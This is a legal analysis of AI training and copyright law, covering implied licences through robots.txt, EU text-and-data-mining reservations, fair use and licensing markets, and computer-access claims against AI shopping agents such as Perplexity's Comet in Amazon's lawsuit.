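Pomerantz draws two conditions from these cases. Industry practice must make it clear to owners that others may read their inaction as permission, and the owner must have known how to refuse and chosen not to. She argues that AI training could come to meet both. Owners can already name AI crawlers in robots.txt, publish a newer ai.txt file, add a "noai" tag to their pages, or use the opt-out forms that some AI companies provide. If these tools become standard, a court might treat an owner's failure to use them as a licence to train. This defence would be simpler than fair use and might leave AI companies with less reason to pay for licences. Pomerantz does not present it as settled law, and she warns that a search engine usually benefits the site it indexes while a model may compete with it, and that small businesses would struggle with the burden of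 opting out.

The first condition was still some way from being met in October 2024, when the most detailed measurements available end. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* examined about 40,000 consistently popular websites and found that 8 to 14 per cent, depending on popularity, had told at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, only 17 used the "noai" tag. The Nevada judge called Google's tag a well-known industry standard, but that description does not fit "noai". Robots.txt has been standard for decades, but for managing search engines and server load.

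The same researchers surveyed 203 artists, and 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Of those who had, 38 ran a personal website, and 27 of these had not used the file. So at most 27 of the 203 resembled Field in knowing about the file and not using it on their own site. Their most common reason was not knowing how to use it, and some had no control over the file. The survey went out through artists' networks and attracted people who already worried about AI. Well over half used Glaze, a tool that alters images to frustrate training. Artists in general probably know less about robots.txt than this group did.

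Their silence was not a sign that they were content. Over 97 per cent said they would want a mechanism that blocked AI crawlers, and three quarters of those who had just learned about robots.txt said they would probably use it.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Among the eight most popular hosting services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit their robots.txt file. Squarespace offered a switch that asked AI crawlers to stay away, and 17 per cent of the artists there had used it. On Carbonmade, a small portfolio service, every site refused AI crawlers because all its customers had the same file. A site's refusal or silence may therefore reflect the host's choice, so either one is little evidence of what the artist wants.

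This evidence counts heavily against an implied licence from individual artists. It is weaker against one from a large publisher, whose lawyers and engineers mean it could well meet the second condition. But large publishers were quicker to object, and many have since sold licences. The researchers found that 484 popular sites had lifted their restrictions on OpenAI's crawler by October 2024, many of them after their owners signed deals with the company. When companies pay some owners for permission, it is harder to infer that the others gave it for free.

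Even if a court did infer a licence, it would be limited. American law requires an exclusive licence to be in writing, so an implied one could not stop rival AI companies from using the same pages, and on the reasoning in *Parker* an unpaid owner could end it by objecting. Revocation works well for a search engine's cache because the engine deletes the copy. Once a developer has trained a model on the page, however, revocation would do little beyond preventing further downloads. An implied licence for training could therefore be legally revocable but almost permanent in practice, which is a good reason for courts to ask for clearer evidence of consent than they did in 2006.

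### What The New York Times should have known

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles. OpenAI argued that the claims about its training sets from 2019 and 2020 came too late. This is a limitation defence rather than a claim of consent, but like acquiescence it depends on what the owner should have noticed. Courts in New York start copyright's three-year limitation period when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care, so OpenAI had to show that The Times should have known by 27 December 2020.

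OpenAI said that its training on The Times's work was common knowledge by then. It pointed to a May 2020 article on Microsoft's website about models that learned from billions of public web pages, and to a November 2020 Times article in which Cade Metz wrote that GPT-3 learned by analysing nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. It seems odd for an owner to plead ignorance of a practice that its own newspaper has described.

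In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the argument in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. He found that OpenAI had not explained why The Times would have known of the Microsoft article, and that neither text revealed that OpenAI had copied The Times's own works. Copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and the Second Circuit Court of Appeals had recently refused to make an exception for sophisticated ones. The ruling came before the parties had exchanged evidence, so OpenAI could still prove that somebody at The Times knew earlier.

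Stein's reasoning would also weaken most claims that publishers acquiesced before 2023. A publisher that knew a company trained on "the internet" did not necessarily know that the company had copied its own archive. Much of the copying was also indirect. According to the publishers' complaints, OpenAI used Common Crawl, a third party's copy of a large part of the web, and assembled other collections from links that people had posted on Reddit. A publisher could have blocked Common Crawl's crawler, but it would have had to guess that Common Crawl's data was going into a commercial product. The publicity around ChatGPT and the announcement of OpenAI's named crawler in August 2023 have made it much harder for publishers to claim that they did not know.

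### "Keep off the grass"

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, had objected. It alleged that it used robots.txt files to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away, and that OpenAI, after encouraging site owners to use such files, reconfigured the crawler to ignore them. One of its claims was under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids circumventing a technical measure, such as encryption, that "effectively controls access" to a work.

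Judge Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Three days later he refused to let Ziff Davis rewrite the claim. According to Barry Sookman's blog, Ziff Davis stressed in the new version that reputable crawlers obey the file by default, and Stein replied that the file still worked only if the crawler's maker chose to obey it. Ziff Davis's contributory infringement allegations, which concern what users do with the model, went ahead.

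*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling interprets one section of one statute and leaves open whether crawlers must honour the file under other laws, though a scraper would certainly cite the ruling. The file can still be evidence that the owner objected. In the English car park case, a sign with no barrier was enough to show the owner's objection, and a sign on a lawn shows the same. A company that ignored Ziff Davis's file would find it very hard to claim an implied licence from Ziff Davis. OpenAI's alleged recommendation of the file could even support an estoppel against OpenAI if a publisher had relied on it and gone without stronger defences, though Stein did not have to decide that.

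An American owner who leaves out a signal can lose the claim under *Field*, but under the Ziff Davis ruling, a signal does not get the legal protection given to access controls. An owner who wants that protection has to install an actual barrier, such as a paywall or a service that blocks crawlers.

### Silence as permission by statute

European legislators have decided when an owner's silence permits copying, a question American judges are still working out. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the directive gives the example of a machine-readable reservation. A separate article lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions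 mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of that exception.

Article 4 itself permits the copying unless the owner reserves the right, so a court does not have to treat an owner's silence as consent. An artist who has never heard of robots.txt is therefore in the same position as a publisher who considered it carefully and reserved nothing. This is harsh on the artist, but it has an advantage over acquiescence because the company's protection does not grow with time. An owner who reserves the right after ten years of silence can stop new copying just as effectively as one who did so on the first day. However, a late reservation probably does not affect copies that the company lawfully made earlier, and it does not undo training already done on them.

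The hard question has been what counts as a reservation. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit association that built a free collection of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from an agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs from accessing the site.

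The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research, so it did not have to decide whether the terms were a valid reservation, but it said they probably were. If AI can understand ordinary language, a reservation written in ordinary language is arguably machine-readable. It would be strange to let developers build such systems but require owners to write their reservations in code.

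The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and took a stricter view of the terms. It held that a machine must be able to read a reservation and act on it automatically, judged by the technology at the time of the copying. Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could do that with the agency's wording, so LAION could also rely on the general mining exception. On this reading, the same wording might fail as a reservation in 2021 and succeed in 2026, and an owner cannot easily tell when the change happened. The court allowed a further appeal.

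An Amsterdam court was also strict in 2024, in a case that the Dutch publisher DPG Media and others brought against a news-monitoring company. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked certain AI crawlers by name, and the court held that this did not reserve their rights against a company the files did not name. On that reasoning, owners who block crawlers by name have to update their files as new crawlers appear.

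The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act commits its signatories to follow robots.txt. A file that Koster's standard describes as a request can thus have legal consequences in Europe, because the law recognizes the owner's refusal.

### Like Company v Google

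The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this. Its first case on generative AI comes from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding advisory opinion, and they then began deliberating.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training was not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. For completeness, Szpunar added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of his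 views on these hypothetical matters as provisional. The opinion is a favourable signal for AI companies, but they cannot yet safely rely on it.

Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch an article live to answer a user's question. They may infringe the publisher's right if they bypass a paywall or another effective barrier, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's way of telling the story, so that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The publisher's example may well fail this test, because its article reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, while Gemini's summary described a pool, with exact dimensions, that the article never mentioned.

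Google had also argued that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. If the judges agree with him, European companies could treat an owner's silence as consent to mining, where the statute provides for it, but would find it much harder to argue that silence also implies consent to chatbot answers. The American judges in *MidlevelU* drew a similar distinction between indexing a blog and republishing it.

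Any system that requires owners to refuse assumes that they can do so without serious harm to themselves. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion rests on the premise that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, and that no competition authority has found this to be true. The premise is doubtful for any publisher that would lose its search traffic by refusing. By contrast, the International Court of Justice could fairly expect Siam to complain about a map, since Siam had every reason to object and a foreign ministry that could do so.

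## Training on copyrighted work: how habit and investment enter the fair use test

An American publisher that has always blocked AI crawlers may still lose a copyright suit over training, because fair use does not depend on the owner's consent. The owner's past conduct therefore matters less than it does for acquiescence, and what others do matters more, especially whether companies usually pay for the kind of copying in dispute.

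### The four factors

Judges developed fair use case by case, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act tells judges to consider at least four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education.
2. The nature of the work, since copying a novel is harder to justify than copying a factual report.
3. How much the defendant copied.
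4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together, and the first and fourth usually decide the case. Under the first, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Google scanned millions of books without permission to build a search tool that showed readers only snippets, and in 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this was fair use. By contrast, a student who photocopies a textbook to avoid buying it has no new purpose and costs the publisher a sale.

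The fair use factors listed in the statute do not include custom or money already spent. Both can still influence the result. Custom does so mainly through the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work, because a judge has to decide which markets count.

### A market that exists only if people pay

Lost sales are fairly easy to assess, but lost licence fees are harder because anyone who copies without a licence has not paid for one. Counting every unpaid fee as harm would make the fourth factor always favour the owner, while counting none would leave owners unprotected in markets where buyers do pay. Judges therefore ask whether a market exists for the particular use, which depends partly on whether people have been paying for it.

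Two photocopying disputes show the difference this makes. In the first, the National Institutes of Health and the National Library of Medicine copied journal articles for researchers, and the publisher Williams & Wilkins sued. In 1973 the Court of Claims held 4–3 that the copying was fair use. It thought the publisher had not proved substantial harm, and it feared that stopping the copying would hurt medical research. In 1978 the Copyright Clearance Center opened and began selling photocopying licenses on publishers' behalf.

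The second dispute was *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco employed several hundred scientists, and the two sides agreed to test the case on one of them, Donald Chickering, who kept photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* in his files. The Second Circuit ruled 2–1 against Texaco. Chief Judge Newman tried to limit the risk of circular reasoning by counting only lost licensing fees in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Copyright Clearance Center's licences met that test. He thought it sensible that unlicensed copying should be considered less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it.

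Judge Jacobs replied in dissent that the market would not develop unless courts first rejected Texaco's defence, yet the lack of a market was a reason to accept the defence. Texaco later settled for a seven-figure sum and agreed to buy licences from the Center, so the lawsuit enlarged the market.

The law professor Wendy Gordon had set out a respectable rationale for Newman's view in 1982. If users cannot practically buy permission, forbidding the copying stops useful work and earns the author nothing. That reason for excusing them disappears once they can buy permission cheaply. But the outcome then depends on how well owners have organised licensing. When publishers sued Georgia State University over book excerpts that professors had posted for students, the trial judge asked, excerpt by excerpt, whether the publisher offered a licence for digital use. Where it did not, the fourth factor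 favoured the university. An appeals court approved this approach in 2014, though it sent the case back on other points. If judges treated AI training the same way, the Associated Press, which has sold OpenAI a licence, would have a better claim than a blogger whom nobody has offered to pay.

### How the loop gathers force

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), the law professor James Gibson explained how this circularity can enlarge owners' rights without any legislator or judge deciding to do so, a process he called doctrinal feedback. Fair use is hard to predict, and a user who guesses wrong can face heavy damages, so cautious users buy licences that they may not need. Judges then take the licences as evidence of a market, which weakens the next user's defence and gives that user more reason to buy a licence.

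Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 1,000 books and can license them for $2 million. Its lawyers think it has an 80 per cent chance of winning on fair use, and that losing would cost $30,000 a book, or $30 million. If the owners are sure to sue, copying without a licence has an expected cost of $6 million (20 per cent of $30 million), so the developer buys the licence even though it would probably have won. In the next dispute, the owners show the judge that contract. If the contract lowers the next developer's chances to 60 per cent, the expected cost of copying rises to $12 million, and the owners can raise their price.

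The loop can also favour the copier. Suppose owners sue only one time in ten. The first developer's expected cost falls to $600,000, so it copies without paying, and its competitors do the same. When an owner finally sues, it has no contracts to show, and the judge may conclude that there is no market to harm. Other developers then learn from the ruling that they need not pay. How often owners sue in the early years therefore has a large effect on the law, although most of them will not know it.

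Judges can stop a habit of paying for licences from weighing against fair use by finding that the use is transformative. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band after failing to agree a price with the owner. It had paid other owners for pictures in the same book. The Second Circuit held that those payments did not prevent the publisher from relying on fair use, because an owner cannot claim a market for transformative uses merely by showing that some people pay. Whether courts find AI training transformative under the first factor may therefore decide whether licences count at all.

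### From university datasets to commercial models

For years, hardly anyone paid for training data. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (Lee, 2025) traces the practice to university researchers, who took decades to discover that models improve with larger and more varied training sets. Companies then adopted the method.

Companies sometimes used researchers' datasets too. In 2015, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books from Smashwords, a website for self-published authors. Three years later, OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, and Google used it to train BERT, a language model it later built into its search engine.

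Lee wants judges to examine this history and ask whether the universities' training was fair. He thinks it was, because the researchers used the works for a further purpose, to develop new AI. He argues that companies share that purpose, and that releasing a model to the public makes the use more transformative because people can then create new works with it. He would judge a model's outputs separately, so a chatbot's reproduction of an article could infringe even if the training had been fair.

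The history of academic copying helps the companies on one point. They adopted an established research method, which makes it harder to portray training as a scheme to take other people's work. The history is much weaker evidence that owners accepted commercial training. Few authors knew about the academic datasets, and those who did had little reason to sue a university laboratory that sold nothing. Companies that sell the results should not simply get the benefit of the universities' years of free copying. The first fair use factor also distinguishes commercial use from nonprofit educational use, and Texaco lost its fair use defense even though its copying was for a scientist's research.

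### Does a market for training licences count?

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI training within two days. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was transformative. He compared the authors' complaint that it would lead to competing works to a complaint about schools teaching children to write. The authors also said they were losing fees from an emerging market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market might develop, but said it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", which implies that it would make no difference how many developers signed licences.

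In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also refused to count lost licence fees, because counting them for a transformative use would make the test circular. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences before it turned to pirate libraries, but under his approach those discussions did not affect the fourth factor.

Chhabria nevertheless thought that authors could often win by arguing what he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels might help people produce so many new ones that the originals sell fewer copies, even if none of the new books resembles any of the old. The thirteen authors who had sued Meta barely argued this and offered no useful evidence, so Meta won. But he expected that in many cases developers would need to pay. If other judges follow him, developers will have good reason to buy licences, and a licensing market could develop even though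 no judge had counted such a market as a reason to require payment.

Judge Stephanos Bibas had taken the opposite view on licences four months earlier, in Thomson Reuters's lawsuit against Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. It had refused Ross a licence. Bibas held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its data to train its own tools (quoted in Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross lost the point partly because it had not shown that there was no such potential market. If the copier has to prove that a market could not develop, a market that does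 not yet exist can count against it.

Sag thought Bibas was wrong to treat the fourth factor as the most important, but conceded that his finding on it might be reasonable because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw. Bibas cautioned that "only non-generative AI is before me today" (quoted by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, 2025). He also let Ross appeal before the rest of the case was finished because, according to another firm, Stevens & Lee (2026), the law was unclear.

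At the hearing in June 2026, both sides relied on past practice to argue about whether training data had a market. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters pointed out that Ross had paid a third party after failing to get a licence, which suggested that training data had buyers. Ross replied that there was no market, since nobody else had used headnotes for AI. The first company to copy something for a new purpose can always make Ross's argument, so that argument proves little about whether a market would have developed.

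In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions graded by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the ruling covered 2,243 of those headnotes. Ross then advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

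Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find the law. They decided the fourth factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Judges can assess that kind of ordinary lost business without asking whether anyone sells training licences. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling as holding that an existing or emerging licence market defeats fair use. This goes further than the court's own summary of its reasons, which mentions Ross's ambition to compete directly and the similarity of purpose, but not licences.

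The court also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions, so the ruling does not settle whether training a chatbot is fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately. Publishers will like that the court looked past the training to the purpose of the finished product. If a chatbot tells readers the news, a judge who follows that approach might find its purpose close to a newspaper's. A judge who treats training as a separate use, as Alsup did, would probably find the training transformative.

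### The price of a pirated book

Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that keeping them to build a permanent collection was not fair use. After he allowed authors to sue as a class, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works. According to Mills, the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

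If a jury had found the infringement wilful, it could have awarded up to $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion in total. Anthropic paid roughly 2 per cent of that maximum, which is the kind of caution Gibson described, though on a much larger scale.

The settlement is strictly a benchmark for piracy, although Mills calls it one for developers that train on unlicensed material. Alsup had held the training itself fair, and the settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors' agents can still quote $3,000 a book in negotiations. If developers agree to pay close to that, their contracts will be evidence of a market, which the settlement figure was not.

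### "Settled expectations"

AI companies also have an argument that does not depend on any market. In October 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told a public inquiry by the US Copyright Office that investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI on the understanding that copyright law allowed any copying needed to extract statistical facts (a16z, 2023). It said a change would "significantly disrupt settled expectations". The firm also referred to at least ten years of "investment-backed expectations", a phrase from the law on when government must compensate owners for regulating their property.

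The expectation had some legal basis. a16z cited decisions that had allowed companies to copy whole works for search engines, book search and video game emulators. But no American court had yet decided whether training a generative model was fair use, so investors were extrapolating from cases about other technologies.

The Association of American Publishers responded that December in its *Reply Comments* (2023). It argued that the investors' expectations "have no basis in the law", because training was an entirely new use and fair use depends on the particulars of each case. It said developers had "gambled on a flawed assumption". It added that owners had expectations too, that AI companies would ask for consent and plan on licensing what they did not own.

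Both sides overstated their case. The investors' reading of the law was at least plausible, as the later rulings for Anthropic and Meta show, but it was far from settled, since Lee had counted fifty copyright suits against AI companies by September 2025. Investors' expectations about how judges will rule are not a reason for judges to rule that way. The companies need the argument from investment only if training is not fair use, and in that case they invested by mistake. Who should pay for that mistake is a separate policy question.

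a16z also argued that licensing was "all but impossible", which fits the legal test better. The firm said that models learn from billions of texts, many by authors who cannot be identified, and that deals with a few large owners cover only a small part of what developers need. Under *Texaco*, a market that is unlikely to develop does not count. Licensing deals signed since 2023 weaken this argument for news agencies and book publishers, but it still holds for most customer reviews and forum posts.

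In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office adopted much the same reasoning as *Texaco*. The Office said the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed training where developers can get licences that meet their needs, and may favour fair use where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. Each large deal a developer signs therefore makes its next unlicensed use of similar material a little harder to defend, at least before a judge who accepts that the availability of licences counts under that factor.

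### The Justice Department takes a side

The dispute with the most at stake is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times filed an amended complaint on 21 August 2026. When the federal government intervened eleven days later, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

The Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed about 10 million registered works. Lee calculates that statutory damages for The Times alone would be $7.5 billion at the minimum of $750 a work and $300 billion at the ordinary maximum of $30,000. For wilful infringement they could reach $1.5 trillion, three times what OpenAI was worth in September 2025. These figures assume that a court would count every article separately, which it might not do. The Times also wants the court to order the destruction of the models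 and training sets.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, supports OpenAI on training. The Department argues that training teaches a model statistical patterns and shows nothing to the public, so judges should assess it separately from anything a chatbot later writes. It also disputes Chhabria's dilution theory. Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and the Department says that under Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him something every time she published.

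The Department warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licensing fees, most of which would go to long-established media companies. It takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible, but observes that publishers can sell access to live, paywalled or proprietary material whether or not training is fair use, and that some have done so. This matters for the loop because, if developers are paying for access that a crawler could not get, their contracts do not show that anyone pays for permission to copy open web pages. Publishers can reply that a contract may cover both access and permission to copy without pricing them separately.

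In a footnote, the Department says it does not contend that the activities in the lawsuit "were authorized or consented to by the Government". Under the statute it cites, if a contractor infringes a copyright for the government and with its authorisation or consent, the owner must seek compensation from the United States instead of suing the contractor. The footnote therefore keeps the United States from having to pay for any infringement in this case. It also means that OpenAI has the government's support in court but cannot say that the government authorised its copying.

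A statement of interest does not bind Judge Stein, and a later administration could argue the opposite. The government has also been inconsistent. The Copyright Office's report accepted both licensing markets and a version of market dilution, but the Department says the Office's view deserves no deference. A company claiming to have relied on the government's position would have to specify which one. The filing may still make it more awkward for the government to change course later, because companies can quote it.

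Ross tried to use the filing in its appeal, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters disputed the filing's relevance. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross that same month.

### Has any court given weight to sunk investment?

No American court appears to have treated the money a defendant has already spent as a reason to call its copying fair. The Supreme Court came closest in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of the Java programming interface so that programmers could write software for Android phones using familiar commands. The Court held that this was fair, partly because of "programmers' investment in learning" the interface, which Oracle could otherwise have exploited. This reliance interest belonged to the programmers and concerned the material that Google copied. The Court did not count Google's own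 spending on Android in its favour. Users of ChatGPT have also put time into learning to work with it, but that skill is unrelated to The Times's articles, and they could use it just as well on a model trained under licence.

*Google v. Oracle* does help AI companies in another way, by allowing judges to consider the public benefits of the copying under the fourth factor, much as the Court of Claims considered medical research in 1973. Those benefits may look greater as more people depend on a product, so delay can help the defendant. When the Times sued in December 2023, judges had far less evidence of chatbots' usefulness than they had in late 2026.

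Judges have otherwise been unsympathetic to warnings about disruption. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), freelance journalists complained that publishers had put their articles into electronic databases without permission. The Times, then defending unlicensed use, warned that a ruling for the freelancers would leave gaps in the historical record. Justice Ginsburg answered that speculation about future harms was "no basis for this Court to shrink authorial rights", and that the parties could negotiate payment. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria dismissed as ridiculous the suggestion that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI development. He reasoned that if the companies needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them. Ross told the Third Circuit in March 2026 that the government "heavily relies on AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National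 Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), but it still lost.

This reluctance makes sense because, if spending made copying fair, a company could improve its defence by copying more and building faster. That would give the largest infringer the strongest claim and leave a start-up that had waited for permission with none.

Investment matters more once a court has found infringement and must choose a remedy. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts have also followed in copyright, judges do not grant injunctions automatically and must consider the hardship to each side and the public interest. OpenAI could therefore oppose an order to destroy its models by citing what it has spent, how many people use them, and any delay by the copyright owners. Even if it succeeded, it would have no right to train its next model on their work for free.

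## AI agents on other people's websites: from tolerated access to protected access

An AI agent that orders shoes for a customer copies little that copyright protects, so American shops that object to agents rely mainly on computer access laws. The most important is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply it to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court ruled for the developer, even though Amazon, which brought the case, had objected to the agent before its release.

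### "Access" and "authorization"

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. The computer's owner can also sue if this caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Congress was worried about break-ins. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from the digital rights group and its allies, recounts an incident from a 1986 Senate report in which a gang of teenagers got into a New York cancer centre's system and could have changed patients' radiation doses. At the time, the internet linked about 2,000 networks, and few people ever used somebody else's computer. The Act does not define "without authorization", and website owners have since tried to apply it to many kinds of unwelcome visitors.

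In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the website owner's objection was decisive. Power Ventures ran a site that put a person's social networks on one page. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it used those accounts to send messages promoting itself. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the users' permission had arguably been enough at first, but held that Power had no authorization once it received Facebook's letter. The judges compared this to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If he arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, the key does not entitle him to return. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this rule lets a platform shut out a third party whatever the platform's users have agreed to share.

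The Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even for an improper reason. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot get into a system or a part of it. It also said that "access" in computing means entering a system or one of its parts, such as a file or folder.

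The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), where an analytics company had collected public profiles. The judges reasoned that a public web page has no gate, so there is no authorization for its owner to withdraw. LinkedIn's letter telling hiQ to stop therefore had no effect under the Act. *Power Ventures* still applied to pages behind a password, where an owner's objection could make a visitor a trespasser. Shopping agents work on both kinds of page, since anyone can look at a product on Amazon but only a logged-in customer can check out or see past orders.

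### Amazon objects

In July 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Citing Amazon's complaint, HaystackID, a company that manages evidence for lawsuits, reports that Amazon pressed Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

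Amazon had also tried to block the Assistant, but had no lasting success because it could not easily tell when the Assistant was at work. A browser identifies itself to each site with a line of text called the user-agent string. Comet used the same string as Google's Chrome, and Perplexity declined to add anything that would reveal the Assistant. Amazon complained that this was covert and broke its terms of service. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon also said the Assistant worsened security by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers.

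On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided. She thought the question was close but, as Cooley explains, found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access to password-protected accounts, whether or not the account holders had. This was essentially the rule in *Power Ventures*. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. The order never took effect, because two Ninth Circuit judges paused it for the length of the appeal on 17 March, the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

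### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon. The Comet browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The AI systems there choose the next step and send back an instruction, such as typing "phone charger" into the search box. The Assistant does so, the browser requests the next page, and the cycle repeats.

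Amazon exchanges data only with the user's browser, including at login, when the password stays on the user's device. But Perplexity's servers may receive a picture of whatever account page is on the screen.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, started from the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. *Van Buren* requires entry into a computer, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was the user who gained access, with the Assistant's help.

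The point about tools cannot support that conclusion on its own. Companies always use computers through software, and the definition of "whoever" that the judges cited, from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, includes corporations. Power Ventures' software was a tool too. If the Assistant is a tool, someone must be using it, and that could be the user or Perplexity. The user sets the task, but Perplexity's servers determine most of the clicks. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity, and Perplexity is then entering", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. On that view, the case would have looked much like *Power Ventures*.

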